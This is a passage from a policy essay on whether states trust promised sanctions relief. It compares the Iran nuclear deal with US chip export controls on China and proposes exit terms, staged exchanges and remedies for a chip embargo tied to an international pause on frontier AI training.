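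These permissions were separate from the oil licence and the memorandum. The remittance rule had allowed families to send money since October 2012, according to Steptoe's *Treasury launches new broad Iran sanctions initiative and expands secondary sanctions risk* (2026). The rule had remained in force through the first maximum pressure campaign. Suspending it increased the pressure, but also added to what a future agreement would have to restore.

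Negotiations resumed in the autumn. On November 9, Salem (2026) reported talks in *US and Iran are quietly negotiating as Middle East remains on edge*. The next day, Sputnik's *US, Iran Nearing Preliminary Nuclear Deal* (2026) cited an Al Arabiya report that Qatar and Pakistan had proposed a deal. Iran would limit enrichment to 3.67%, the old JCPOA level, and readmit inspectors. Washington would release $6–9 billion of frozen assets, and the strait and Iran's ports would reopen. The terms are uncertain because Sputnik is a Russian state outlet and Al Arabiya's sources were anonymous.

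On November 12 Trump wrote that the United States did not need a deal because "we’ve got their money … and we’ve got their Strait!" He told Vance, who had recently written to Tehran proposing direct talks, to focus on crime in American cities. A target has less reason to expect its frozen money back when the coercer describes that money as a prize.

By November 21 the talks had stalled over uranium. According to Republic World's *‘Risk of Renewed Conflict’*, again citing Al Arabiya, Washington wanted written guarantees that Iran would eliminate its enriched stockpile and never resume enrichment. Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, wanted assurances against another war and asked what the point of an agreement would be "if it is violated two months later and war resumes."

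On November 22, Trump said he was inclined to resume strikes in the new year if there was no agreement, according to JNS's *Trump signals renewed Iran strikes after New Year if no deal reached* (2026). The Times of Israel's *Qatar touts efforts to revive US-Iran talks despite months-long deadlock* (2026) reports that on December 1 Qatar was still trying to revive the negotiations, while the American blockade was back in force and mines were damaging tankers in the strait.

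The IAEA meanwhile did not know the condition of Iran's uranium. Its report of November 13 described regular vehicle traffic at the tunnels in Isfahan where the agency believes Iran stores uranium enriched to 20% and 60%. The agency also asked for the design of an enrichment plant in the same complex. Iran had disclosed that plant in June 2025, and inspectors were due to visit on the day Israel attacked.

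### Did the bargain fail because Washington could withdraw relief?

This explanation fits the period from 2018 to 2022 well. Iran kept to the limits while it received relief, stayed within them for another year hoping Europe would replace what it had lost, and exceeded them when that hope faded. It then made a guarantee one of its main demands. Iraq's concessions in the 1990s followed a similar pattern.

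Iran knew in 2015 that a later president could cancel the waivers, and it signed anyway. It signed again in June 2026, after two attacks during negotiations. Revocable relief can therefore still win concessions, but Iran gave up less in advance the second time. In 2015 it shipped out nearly all its enriched uranium before the main relief arrived, while in 2026 it promised to freeze its programme and reopen a strait that it could close again.

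The explanation also barely addresses the use of force. Even sanctions relief written into a treaty would not have prevented Israel's attack in June 2025, and Araghchi's complaint in November was mainly about war. As with Libya, a promise about sanctions did not cover the harm Iran came to fear most.

### Did the deal give too much for limits that expired?

Critics of the JCPOA argue that Iran needed only to wait. Its economy would have recovered, it would have kept its missiles and allies, and after 2031 it would have been free to enrich uranium on an industrial scale. Nobody can test this argument because the deal did not last long enough.

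However, events after 2018 count against withdrawal as a remedy. In July 2019 Iran exceeded limits that would have bound it until 2031, and eight years of intermittent pressure and two military campaigns had not produced a stricter agreement by December 2026. Critics can fairly answer that Biden enforced the sanctions less strictly than they wanted, but they still have to explain why Iran would have accepted a larger demand from a government whose promise it trusted less.

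The criticism is more useful for explaining American behaviour. Many American politicians thought the bargain was bad, so relief was likely to end when they gained power. A coercer's domestic opponents affect *r*, and the target can see how many votes they have. Stricter terms might have won over some of the American politicians and made the relief last longer, if Iran had accepted those terms.

### Were Iran's aims decisive?

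It is also possible that no terms would have lasted, because Iran's leaders wanted to be able to build a bomb and treated agreements as pauses. Iran hid its plant at Natanz, pursued weapons work until 2003, and insisted on enrichment in almost every later negotiation. While Biden was offering to restore the deal, it enriched uranium to 60%, far above what power stations need. In 2026 it fired on ships less than three weeks after signing the memorandum.

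But constant aims can't explain why the same supreme leader approved both the limits of 2015 and the 60% enrichment of 2021. Even if he always wanted the option of a bomb, the deal persuaded him to move much further away from it for several years, which is what the other powers wanted in return for sanctions relief. Iran's leaders may also want a weapon more after two wars than they did in 2015, but outsiders have no records like Saddam's tapes to check whether they do.

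Iran's aims most plausibly ruled out some bargains, including a permanent end to enrichment, but left room for the one it made in 2015. The American withdrawal then made a bargain of that size much harder to repeat. Iran could at least recover what it had given up, because it had kept its engineers and most of its knowledge. It exceeded the old stockpile cap eight months after the last sanctions returned. A holdout that had paused frontier training might not recover so easily.

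## What US chip controls have taught China about American promises

China has watched the United States grant Iran sanctions relief and then withdraw it. It also has four years of direct experience with American controls on AI chips. Chinese officials judging a promise to end a chip embargo would probably give that experience more weight, because it involves the same goods and the same government departments.

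### Controls that China could not negotiate away

Washington used to follow a "sliding scale" approach, staying a couple of generations ahead of rivals in important technologies. President Biden's national security adviser rejected that approach three weeks before the first broad chip controls, saying the United States had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips (Sullivan, 2022, *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*).

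A control meant to preserve the American lead has no natural end. If Chinese chips improve, the lead shrinks and Washington has a reason to tighten the control. If they don't, officials can say the control is working and should stay.

On October 7, 2022, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which writes and enforces American export controls, restricted China's access to advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. In *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), BIS said it aimed to limit China's ability to buy or make high-end chips with military uses. It would deny licences by default for equipment going to advanced chip plants owned by Chinese companies, and it named nothing China could do to end the restrictions.

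BIS knew how to write exit terms and included some in a second rule that same day. If Chinese officials prevented American inspectors from checking how a firm used its imports, BIS would put the firm on a watch list after 60 days. After another 60-day process, it could move the firm to the Entity List, whose members need a licence to receive controlled American goods. BIS also took nine firms off the watch list that day because they had met its requirements. This minor rule passes all four tests for coercion because the demand was clear, Beijing could meet it by allowing the checks, and the same agency decided whether a firm had qualified and removed it from the list.

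When Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo visited China in August 2023, Chinese leaders asked her to reduce the main controls. "Of course, I said no," she told reporters. "We don't negotiate on matters of national security" (McDonald 2023, *Gina Raimondo's double message to China*).

Two months later the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tightened the rules, adding a second measure of chip performance to prevent workarounds and requiring licences for sales to Chinese companies' subsidiaries anywhere in the world. BIS's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023) says the changes would close loopholes and keep the controls "durable". Raimondo said the changes would "significantly slow" China's frontier AI and that the administration planned to update the rules "at least annually", according to Export Compliance Daily. Chinese officials could therefore expect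 more restrictions every year, whatever they did.

On December 2, 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced another package of controls, intended to "further impair" China's production of advanced chips (*Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China’s Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors*, 2024). It also added 140 organisations, most of them in China, to the Entity List. China responded by banning exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which manufacturers use in electronics and weapons, as Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *BIS Further Targets China's Ability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024) reports. China had asked for relief without success, so it was now making the controls more damaging to the United States.

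### The H20 ban and its reversal

Nvidia designed the H20 chip in late 2023 to comply with the tightened rules. It reduced the chip's raw computing power, which matters most for training large models, but gave it fast memory, which helps run finished ones. On April 9, 2025, the Trump administration told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China. The restriction was indefinite, and Nvidia expected it to cost $5.5 billion, according to Nellis and Freifeld in *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*. Officials worried that buyers could use the chip's high-speed connections to build supercomputers.

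The timing of the H20 ban suggested other motives. Washington raised tariffs on Chinese goods to 125% on the same day, shortly after China had restricted exports of seven rare earths, metals used in magnets for motors and weapons. On July 14 Nvidia announced that the White House had promised it licences for the H20. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future*, written that month, reports that officials then claimed for the first time that the ban had always been meant as leverage in negotiations. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick suggested that Washington had lifted it in return for rare earth magnets, although Bessent had told the Senate that there would be "no quid pro quo on chips for rare earths".

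Officials may have improvised the bargaining explanation to defend an unpopular reversal. If they did intend the ban as coercion, they concealed the demand, so China couldn't comply with it. Either way, Beijing learned that Washington might trade away a control it had justified on security grounds.

Rhodium Group separates "foundational" controls, which are meant to hold back China's chip and AI industries, from "transactional" ones, which Washington uses to bargain. It counts the restrictions on chipmaking machines as foundational. It counts as transactional the broad restrictions on chip-design software that Washington imposed and withdrew during the 2025 trade war. The withdrawal may have been part of another exchange, because China's competition regulator allowed Synopsys, an American maker of such software, to take over the engineering firm Ansys the day before Nvidia's H20 announcement.

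Beijing can't always tell which kind of control it faces, since the H20 ban seems to have moved from one kind to the other in three months. Beijing would have the same doubt about a pause embargo, which would cover many of the same products.

### The affiliates rule and the trade truce

Before September 2025, a Chinese company on the Entity List could often avoid the restrictions by using an unlisted subsidiary. On September 29, BIS extended the restrictions to foreign companies at least 50% owned by listed firms. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *BIS's 50% Affiliates Rule* (2025), BIS head Jeffrey Kessler said the agency was closing loopholes that harmed national security. He did not indicate in that explanation that the rule was negotiable.

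A month later, the United States agreed to suspend the affiliates rule in exchange for China suspending its export restrictions on rare earths, according to Mondaq's *U.S.-China Trade Truce Extended Two Months* (2026). The two countries reached this truce in South Korea on October 30, and BIS suspended the rule for a year from November 10.

The two governments briefly renewed the bargain in 2026. On September 24 Bessent announced that the truce would run until January 10, 2027, and BIS published a matching extension on November 9, the last day of the original suspension. The extension left the rule in place and unchanged. Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026) explains that the restrictions would return automatically unless BIS acted again, and Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) adds that the agency could restore them earlier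 without notice.

China's relief was just as temporary. Libnanews' *China–United States* (2026) reports that on November 9 Beijing extended its suspension of measures against two groups of American companies by the same two months, but did not promise to remove the measures permanently.

This suspension had lasted 13 months by December 2026, which makes it the best evidence that Washington can keep a bargain with China over export controls. Each side could answer a breach quickly by restoring its own restrictions, a remedy that Iran lacked in 2018. But a company planning a data centre can make little use of a promise that lasts two months.

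### H200 licences and the rule on rented computing

On January 13, 2026, BIS stopped presuming that it would refuse licences to sell Nvidia's H200 to China and began to judge applications case by case. The H200 is one generation behind Nvidia's best chips and, by one estimate, six times as powerful as the H20. Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, a memo for the Institute for Security and Technology, set out the main conditions:

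- Sales must not delay American orders or take factory capacity away from American customers.
- Total shipments to China must not exceed half of equivalent shipments to American users.
- Sellers must identify the final users, and must prevent resale and unauthorised remote access.
- Chips must pass through a laboratory in the United States, where Washington collects a 25% tariff.

These conditions protect American customers, raise revenue and keep the chips from military users. None requires China to slow its AI development, and a civilian laboratory could train a frontier model on H200s while meeting all of them.

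BIS moved in the opposite direction on November 16 with its rule on rented computing. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre they know will give Chinese companies more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. The rule can also apply to chips already installed abroad if a data centre starts renting them to Chinese customers.

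Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that the stated purpose is to stop foreign actors from using American-based computing power to threaten national security. National Law Review's *BIS’s 50% Rule* (2026) connects the rule to allegations that Megaspeed, a Singapore-based partner of Nvidia, had diverted chips to China. BIS will still consider licence applications case by case, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026).

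The new rule came a week after BIS extended the suspension of the affiliates rule. BIS did not break that promise, which covered only the affiliates rule, but Iranian negotiators had feared in 2015 that the US would replace the restrictions it eased with new ones in this way.

### How each step scores on the four tests

| Control | Demand on Beijing | Could Beijing meet it? | Would that end the control? | Who decides and can lift it? |
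|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip and machinery controls, 2022–2024 | None | No demand to meet | No | BIS, but with no test for lifting them |
| H20 ban, April 2025 | None at first; Lutnick later linked it to rare earth magnets | Yes, once it knew | Apparently, though officials disagreed | The White House, through BIS licences |
| Affiliates rule, September 2025 | None at first; then a suspension of rare earth restrictions | Yes | Temporarily | BIS, under a deal between the governments |
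| H200 licences, January 2026 | None; the conditions bind sellers and buyers | Firms can meet them | Only for licensed sales | BIS for exports, Beijing for imports |
| Rented computing, November 2026 | None | No demand to meet | No, though BIS may license some sales | BIS |

Only the affiliates rule came close to passing all four tests, and it did so only after negotiators attached a demand to it. The controls that Washington designed to preserve its lead gave Beijing no experience of winning relief by complying.

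American officials have also been unclear about what the controls are meant to achieve. Kevin Wolf, a former head of export administration at the Commerce Department, said of the Trump administration, "I have no idea what their objective is," according to Tom's Hardware's *America’s AI chip rules keep changing*. In May 2025 BIS announced that it would not enforce Biden's AI Diffusion Rule, which required licences for advanced chips worldwide, but it did not formally rescind the rule until November 2026. Congress was meanwhile considering stricter laws, which could undermine any deal that a president negotiated.

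### Relief for minerals, but not for restraint

Washington's clearest trade was suspending the affiliates rule in exchange for access to rare earths. The H20 reversal and the withdrawal of the software restrictions may also have been trades. All three concerned minerals or commercial disputes. China did not offer to limit its AI development in any of them, and Washington did not ask it to.

The two governments discussed AI safety in 2024. Chris McGuire, who worked on US-China AI policy in Biden's National Security Council, says the Americans sent technical experts to explain the risks both countries faced, while China sent diplomats who complained about chip controls. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, he interprets this as proof that Beijing saw safety talks as a way to get technology. The complaints also show that Beijing wanted relief, and a coalition could try to use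 that. The governments did agree that year that a human would always decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Washington did not ease chip controls alongside that agreement, and it tightened them in December.

Beijing has seen more evidence that retaliation brings relief than that restraint does. Rhodium Group thinks China's mineral restrictions won concessions that Biden's officials had considered impossible. A coalition that imposed a pause embargo should expect China to restrict minerals again before considering a halt to its training runs. To make compliance look better than retaliation, the coalition would have to withstand a shortage of rare earths and offer relief that China could not win by retaliating.

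The record on chip controls is weaker evidence of American bad faith than the Iran case. Washington never promised China that the H20 would stay legal, and Raimondo had said publicly that the rules would keep changing. China has mostly seen the United States avoid making promises about chips rather than break them. A Chinese official would still have trouble estimating *r*, the chance of punishment after compliance, because the United States has never asked China for restraint in AI and then had to deliver relief.

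### Why Beijing held back from buying

When Washington reopened the market, Beijing still limited what Chinese companies could buy. Tang and Tran cite reports from early 2026 that regulators approved imports selectively and warned firms against buying foreign chips unless strictly necessary. In some cases, regulators reportedly also required companies to buy domestic chips, in a ratio of 70 to 30.

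If that ratio of 70 domestic chips to 30 foreign ones applied to every purchase, and to the number of chips rather than their price, it could restrict imports more than the American limits. Tang and Tran cite an estimate that the January rule would allow just under a million H200s into China, more than twice the number of comparable chips that Chinese factories would make in 2026. That implies Chinese output below 500,000, so companies could import at most about 215,000 H200s. Epoch AI's estimate of 1.5 million Huawei chips would raise the limit to about 640,000, still well below what Washington was willing to allow.

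Beijing had discouraged the H20 too. Energy-efficiency rules from 2024 technically barred its installation in data centres, though Rhodium Group notes that the government could use such rules to signal that companies should move to Huawei, even without enforcing them.

Distrust of Washington is one explanation. If a company builds its systems around Nvidia's chips and software, Washington can cut off its supply with a single letter, as it did with the H20. American officials added to the distrust by describing dependence as the goal. Lutnick said he wanted Chinese developers "addicted to the American AI stack". BIS also discouraged the alternative by warning in May 2025 that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere in the world risked violating American law, according to Mondaq's *US Commerce Department Announces New Export Compliance Expectations Related To Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

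But Beijing would have reasons to support its own chipmakers even if it trusted Washington completely. It wanted self-reliance before 2022, and a domestic chip industry brings jobs, skills and military security. The sliding scale adds another incentive, because if Washington lets China buy better chips whenever Huawei catches up, helping Huawei also gets China better American chips. Rhodium Group therefore expects Chinese developers to use Nvidia's products while they invest in replacements. Huawei is reportedly working on software that would let programs written for Nvidia's chips run on Huawei's.

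These investments reduce what a coalition can offer. In the earlier example, a holdout that mostly trusted the coalition paused because complying reduced its expected harm from an embargo by 70 units, while pausing did only 30 units of harm. Suppose domestic chips cut the harm of an embargo from 100 units to 40. If the holdout trusts the coalition as much as before, complying now reduces its expected harm by only (0.9 − 0.2) × 40 = 28 units. That is less than the 30 units of harm from pausing, so the holdout keeps training.

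Relief from US chip controls is still valuable to Chinese companies. They warned of delays after the November restrictions and would probably buy many more American chips if both governments let them. The value of relief to Beijing is less certain, because officials have been willing to leave some of those companies short of chips to protect domestic suppliers.

### The dispute over leverage and trust

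McGuire thinks Washington should increase the pressure before it seeks an agreement. He estimates that China is eight months behind the United States in AI and thinks China believes it can catch up, so it has little interest in limits that would prevent that. He would close the remaining loopholes in the chip controls to widen the gap to 18 or 24 months. In his view, Beijing would then fear American AI enough to want an agreement limiting it, and would comply because superior American models could detect cheating. He would keep export controls out of the talks.

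If China would face the same chip controls whether or not it agreed, the controls would give it no direct reason to agree. But McGuire offers a different reward, limits on American AI, which Beijing might value more than chips. Beijing would still have to believe that a country two years ahead would accept those limits and keep them, and Cebul and colleagues' argument suggests that a larger lead would make this harder to believe. McGuire also says that no agreement could be verified at present, so his plan depends on a prediction about what future models could detect.

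He considers two alternatives and rejects both. Washington could loosen the controls and hope that a stronger China behaved well, or it could wait for a frightening accident to change Beijing's priorities. He points out that the United States and the Soviet Union reached no substantive nuclear agreements until after the Cuban Missile Crisis, and that China's leaders have never been through anything similar.

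Chatham House doubts that American policy can rely so heavily on chips. It criticises both Biden and Trump for treating them as something to withhold or bargain with, when laboratories can adapt to shortages or buy from smugglers. It would add limits on the computing power used for training, controls on who can query advanced models, and identity checks on cloud customers. It also wants a steadier American policy, because the Netherlands, Taiwan and Japan have to plan around each change. If chips are losing importance, Washington should trade its controls soon, whereas McGuire's plan would spend that time tightening them. However, Chatham House accepts that the controls limit Chinese companies' computing power, so they still have bargaining value for now.

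Some critics of the controls argue that Washington already has plenty of leverage over China through its economic and military power but lacks Chinese trust. Neither Biden nor Trump imposed the controls to obtain a pause, so Beijing has no reason to see them as an invitation to one. The critics accept that lifting the controls would not restore relations to their pre-2022 state, and argue only that it would leave more trust than keeping them. Trust between the two countries has recovered from worse. Their armies fought each other in Korea in the 1950s, yet by 2000 the United States was granting China permanent normal trade relations.

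Opponents of easing the controls reply that the diplomatic damage is already done, and that China would take the chips without forgiving the United States. China might also lose interest in a pause, because with equal computing power it would have a good chance of winning the race. In their view, Washington should ease the controls only as part of a treaty, which is also how governments disarm.

Beijing kept building substitutes after Washington relaxed the rules on the H20 and H200. This seems to support the opponents, but neither decision was a fair test of whether relief builds trust. US officials presented the H20 sales as a way to make China dependent, and they could stop the sales at any time. The exchange over the affiliates rule is a better test because each side gave something specific and could see whether the other kept its word. That exchange has lasted, although it hasn't visibly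 weakened China's drive to make its own chips.

If Washington should give up its advantage only as part of a treaty, as the comparison with disarmament implies, it has to be willing to negotiate over the chip controls at some point. Some supporters of pressure may not want that, and McGuire would keep the controls out of negotiations.

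## Exit terms for a chip embargo tied to a pause

The United States has never told China what it would have to do to get the main chip controls lifted. A coalition that wanted a pause would have to write exit terms. It couldn't simply copy the Iran deal, because AI chips differ from oil and banking in two ways.

Lifting a chip embargo would give a holdout the equipment for breaking the pause. Iran could spend oil revenue on centrifuges, but it still had to build them, whereas a holdout could start training on imported chips within weeks. Relief would also be harder to reverse. When Washington restored sanctions on Iran in 2018, it cut off most of the trade it had allowed. If a chip deal collapsed, the coalition could stop further shipments, but it couldn't take back the chips it had already delivered, which would keep working for years.

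A pause also has no completion date. Iran took its main steps by January 2016, and inspectors certified them once, but a state that pauses has to keep refraining from training. Scher and colleagues think the halt might last decades. They suggest lifting it only after conditions are met, such as a years-long record of solving alignment problems (getting AI systems to reliably do what people intend). If the coalition gave all its relief at the start, it would have nothing left to offer in the fifth year, so it has to keep providing relief for as long as the state complies. Chips suit this fairly well because each one is useful for only a few years, so the target will keep needing more.

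### Five kinds of relief

The ratings in this table are rough judgements, and they assume a target like China that already owns many chips.

| Form of relief | Value to the target | How the coalition could withdraw it | Danger if the deal fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensed chips, delivered | High | Stop further deliveries | High, because the chips can train frontier models |
| Supervised computing hosted abroad | Moderate to high | Cut access within hours | Low |
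| Hardware limited to running finished models | Moderate | Stop deliveries, or disable chips that have remote locks | Moderate, because the target may defeat the limits |
| Trade or financial relief | Depends on the sanctions in force | Restore sanctions within weeks | Low to moderate, because money can buy smuggled chips |
| The coalition's own verified pause | Very high for a state afraid of falling behind | Resume training | High, because the race restarts |

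Capping the number of chips delivered would not make them safe. A thousand H100s can exceed MIRI's training limit in under six weeks, so any shipment large enough to interest a major economy could also be used to break the pause. Chipmaking machines are riskier still. The MIRI draft presumes that chip sales between members will be approved, but it requires the whole Executive Council to consent to each transfer of machines, because a state could join, build a chip industry and then leave. The target might want the machines most for the same reason.

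In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose several limits that engineers could try to build into the chips. A FLOP cap would limit how much training a chip could contribute to. Under offline licensing, a chip would need a new permit periodically to keep working. A fixed-set design would let a chip connect only to a small group of others, so that nobody could combine thousands in one training run. Al Ramiah and colleagues concede that not all of these are ready to use, particularly those that require new hardware. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that chips able to resist tampering by a competent state would take two to five years to develop.

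Even if the locks worked, the target might not want the chips. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* recounts how Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over alleged "backdoor security risks" in the H20, citing claims by American experts that the chips could reveal their location or shut down remotely. Nvidia denied that the chips had backdoors. Some American allies have similar worries. According to CSIS, Spain, Portugal and Switzerland reconsidered buying the F-35 fighter partly because its software might give Washington some control over it. An off switch makes chips safer for the coalition to offer as sanctions relief, but it also makes them less valuable to the target.

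Scher and colleagues mention a licensing scheme in which new chips would need approval from several parties to keep running. If every party had to approve each renewal, any one of them could shut down a compliant state's data centres by withholding approval. The coalition could instead have licences renew automatically unless inspectors reported a breach.

Computing hosted abroad avoids most of these problems because the chips never enter the target's territory. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese firms were already renting about a million H100-equivalents overseas, so the coalition could begin by restoring some of that access. Inspectors would need to examine what the chips are being used for because, as CSIS points out, a chip in Singapore could be serving an American university or a Chinese military contractor.

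Relying on computers abroad would still have drawbacks for the target. It would probably not send them military data, and services can run more slowly when users are far away. The host country would also have to withstand American pressure to cut off the target even while it complied. European governments could not keep their firms in Iran after American sanctions returned in 2018, so the coalition would need a host whose data-centre companies depended less on American business. Such a host would be hard to find because these companies run American chips.

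Hardware that can only run finished models is a compromise. With the methods of 2025, training needed much faster connections between chips than running a model did, so slow cables could limit a cluster to running models. New training methods might get around this limit. Running models could also become dangerous if the models were good enough to do AI research themselves. Scher and colleagues judged that the models of August 2025 did not obviously have that ability, but AI has advanced considerably since then.

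The coalition's own pause might be worth more to Beijing than any of these. China's state broadcaster has suggested that American rules should bind American companies first. But China would have to be able to check American data centres, and Washington would have to allow it.

### What the MIRI draft offers, and what it takes back

MIRI recommends giving members access to the coalition's computing clusters for socially beneficial uses, with technical help and cost-sharing for poorer countries. The draft's articles on chips offer less, since they allow members to buy chips but oblige nobody to sell them, and they let the Executive Council limit world production. Members may use their chips only while inspectors can verify what the chips are doing. If the inspectorate decides its methods are no longer good enough, states must switch off their chips even if they have done nothing wrong.

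A state could also find it hard to leave. Article XV requires 12 months' notice. During that year the state must hand over or disable every cluster above the 16-chip limit, along with its advanced chipmaking equipment. After withdrawing, it could still face protective actions, including military ones, if there is credible evidence that it is trying to develop superintelligence.

The rule is reasonable for chips that the coalition supplied, because without it a state could join, fill its data centres and leave. But the rule also covers chips the state owned before joining. China could keep its 1.8 million H100-equivalents by staying out, at least until the coalition attacked them, but would have to surrender them if it joined and later left. If Washington stopped delivering relief three years into the deal, China would have to either remain in a treaty that no longer benefited it or give up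 its chips. In the compliance formula, this makes punishment after complying worse than punishment after defying, so China would need a stronger promise before joining.

A fairer rule would let a state keep its original chips if it left because the coalition had broken its promises. Scher and colleagues could reasonably object that the state could then train whatever models it liked. Inspectors could seal the chips in storage during the pause, so the coalition would at least get some warning if the state broke the seals. I see no version of the rule that fully protects both sides.

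It is also hard to imagine the United States obeying the rule. If it withdrew, it would have to destroy its own clusters or move them to places approved by the Executive Council, whose only other founding member is China.

The continued threat after withdrawal is less objectionable, because it is conditional. A state that left and stayed away from superintelligence would, on paper, be safe. Article XII also gives a state under attack a clear way to end the attack. The attacking government must publish its conditions for stopping, and it must stop once any one of these is true:

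- the coalition certifies that the dangerous activity has ceased
- inspectors verify that the state has surrendered or destroyed the relevant chips or equipment
- the attacking government itself decides that the threat has ended

The draft sets no such conditions for lifting trade sanctions, so a state under a chip embargo would have less clear exit terms than one under bombardment.

### *Chips for Peace* and other offers

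Other proposals focus more on what members would receive. In *Chips for Peace*, O'Keefe (2024), a legal researcher who had previously worked at OpenAI, proposed that the United States and its democratic allies make three linked commitments: to regulate frontier AI at home, to share its benefits, and to use export controls to stop outsiders from undermining the arrangement. States that broke the rules would risk expulsion and lose access to frontier chips and software.

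O'Keefe would let recipient countries help decide which benefits they got. The options include subsidised use of existing models, help adapting them to local needs, computing capacity for running them, and cash. He warns that a recipient could defect and keep the chips or model weights (the learned numbers that make a model work), so benefit-sharing must be "simultaneously empowering to recipient states and robust to their defection." Most of his options meet that test because the coalition can end them without retrieving anything.

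*Chips for Peace* also calls for procedures to restrain powerful members from acting alone, which would help with spoilers. But it asks for safety regulation rather than a pause, and it leaves open whether non-democracies could join. The proposal would be a much better fit for a country that wants AI services than for China.

Several other proposals contain useful pieces of an exit plan:

- Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, has an international agency lift the moratorium if it finds compelling evidence that it can build advanced AI safely. This gives the pause a stated end, though the treaty promises only good-faith cooperation on sharing benefits in the meantime.
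- *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) discusses an international body that would certify whether states met its standards. Certified states would restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones, so a certificate would bring a definite commercial benefit.
- *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes an American-led allied project that would train a frontier model. It could let users in participating states query the model remotely or transfer the model to licensed organisations there. The training would itself break a strict pause, but a coalition would face the same choice with existing models. It could end remote access at any time, whereas it could never be sure of recovering a copied model.
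- CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, suggests helping other countries get useful AI applications so that they feel less need for their own frontier computing. This could make a pause less costly for a small state, but would do little for a government that wants a frontier programme for military or strategic reasons.

### What the terms should say

A coalition could put the main terms on one page:

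1. The coalition demands only that the state stop training above a stated limit. Disputes over Taiwan, trade or human rights carry separate penalties.
2. Compliance means staying below a number that inspectors can check, such as 10²⁴ FLOP, with an updated register of chips every 90 days.
3. An inspectorate that neither side controls decides whether the state has complied.
4. The two sides act in matched steps, beginning with small ones.
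5. If either side fails to deliver, the other receives a remedy that both agreed in advance.
6. Every supplier government signs its part of the relief before the state takes its first step.
7. Relief continues for 12 months after any supplier government announces that it is leaving the deal.

The training limit would probably have to fall, because better algorithms make a given amount of computing more dangerous. In the MIRI draft, the head of the inspectorate can change the limit immediately for 30 days if waiting would be a security risk. A target state could reasonably see a lower limit as a second demand. The terms should therefore explain in advance how the limit can fall, and continue sanctions relief while the state adjusts.

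#### A certifier that the target could accept

An IAEA report triggered Iran's sanctions relief in 2016, but in MIRI's draft agreement the United States and China can each veto the inspectorate's decisions. If China refused to join, the United States would be the only founding member on the council, and China would have to rely on its rival to judge whether it had met the terms for relief.

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier draft published online to accompany the 2025 superintelligence book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, comes closer to neutrality. Its council consists of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected states, and decides most questions by majority vote. Its inspectorate would keep information about declared training runs private unless it found a violation, whereas the later MIRI draft gives that information to Washington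 and Beijing. A holdout might well refuse to tell inspectors where its data centres are if they would pass the locations to a government that could bomb the sites.

The United States might not accept a council that could outvote it. The coalition could instead release the next instalment of relief automatically after a favourable inspection report, unless a large majority of the council voted to stop it. No single government could then block relief, which would protect the target much as snapback protected the powers by letting one government restore sanctions.

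#### Steps that match

Scher and colleagues suggest that states could declare their chips in stages. A state might have 10 days to declare and consolidate data centres with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents, then another 30 days for those with more than 10,000. Staging would give the state more time to hide chips, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge, but it would also create natural points for granting relief. An exchange with China might run as follows.

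| Stage | What the holdout does | What the coalition does |
|---|---|---|
| Opening | Suspends training above the limit and declares its largest data centres | Reopens some rented computing and promises not to attack declared sites |
| Inspection | Admits inspectors and declares smaller clusters | Reopens the rest, grants an amnesty for smuggled chips and opens its own laboratories to inspection |
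| Each later quarter | Stays below the limit | Provides that quarter's computing, hardware or money |

MIRI's staged plan for the United States and China begins with similar disclosures and pledges. None of its stages eases existing export controls, so China would accept limits and inspections without relief in exchange.

The coalition should promise at the start not to attack, because Iran and Libya both had reason to fear military action more than sanctions. It would probably keep an exception for a state caught trying to build superintelligence. The target would then depend on the inspectorate to decide whether it had tried.

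#### Remedies for both sides

If the target cheats, the coalition can simply withhold the next instalment of relief. Under the 2015 deal, Iran's only real remedy if the other parties broke their commitments was to stop observing its nuclear limits. A coalition that believes superintelligence could kill everyone can't give the target the equivalent right to resume frontier training.

Money is a safer remedy. The coalition could deposit the value of a year's sanctions relief in a third country and authorise the inspectorate to release it to the target if the coalition stopped delivering relief. Iran's experience with frozen oil revenue suggests that the deposit should be somewhere American officials can't easily block it. Compensation would not restore two lost years of research, but it would make breaking the promise more expensive for the coalition.

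#### Suppliers and successors

Each supplier government could issue its licences in advance, to take effect once inspectors certify compliance. The EU and the United States used this method in 2015. Taiwan's disputed status makes its consent harder to arrange. Scher and colleagues note that Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty but accepts IAEA inspections under an agreement with the agency and the United States. It could accept a chip treaty in a similar way, though Beijing would then rely partly on a promise from Taipei.

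No clause can fully protect a deal from the next American government. One of the Biden administration's last acts was the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted countries into three groups with different access to chips. By May 8, 2025, a week before the rule was due to take effect, the Trump administration had signalled plans to repeal it, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). Any country that had planned around its group had to redo its plans.

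Requiring twelve months' notice before cancelling the relief would give companies time to adjust, and a deposit would provide some compensation, but neither would stop a president determined to cancel. The target can protect itself better by never making a large concession in return for a distant promise.

### Why small, repeated exchanges work better

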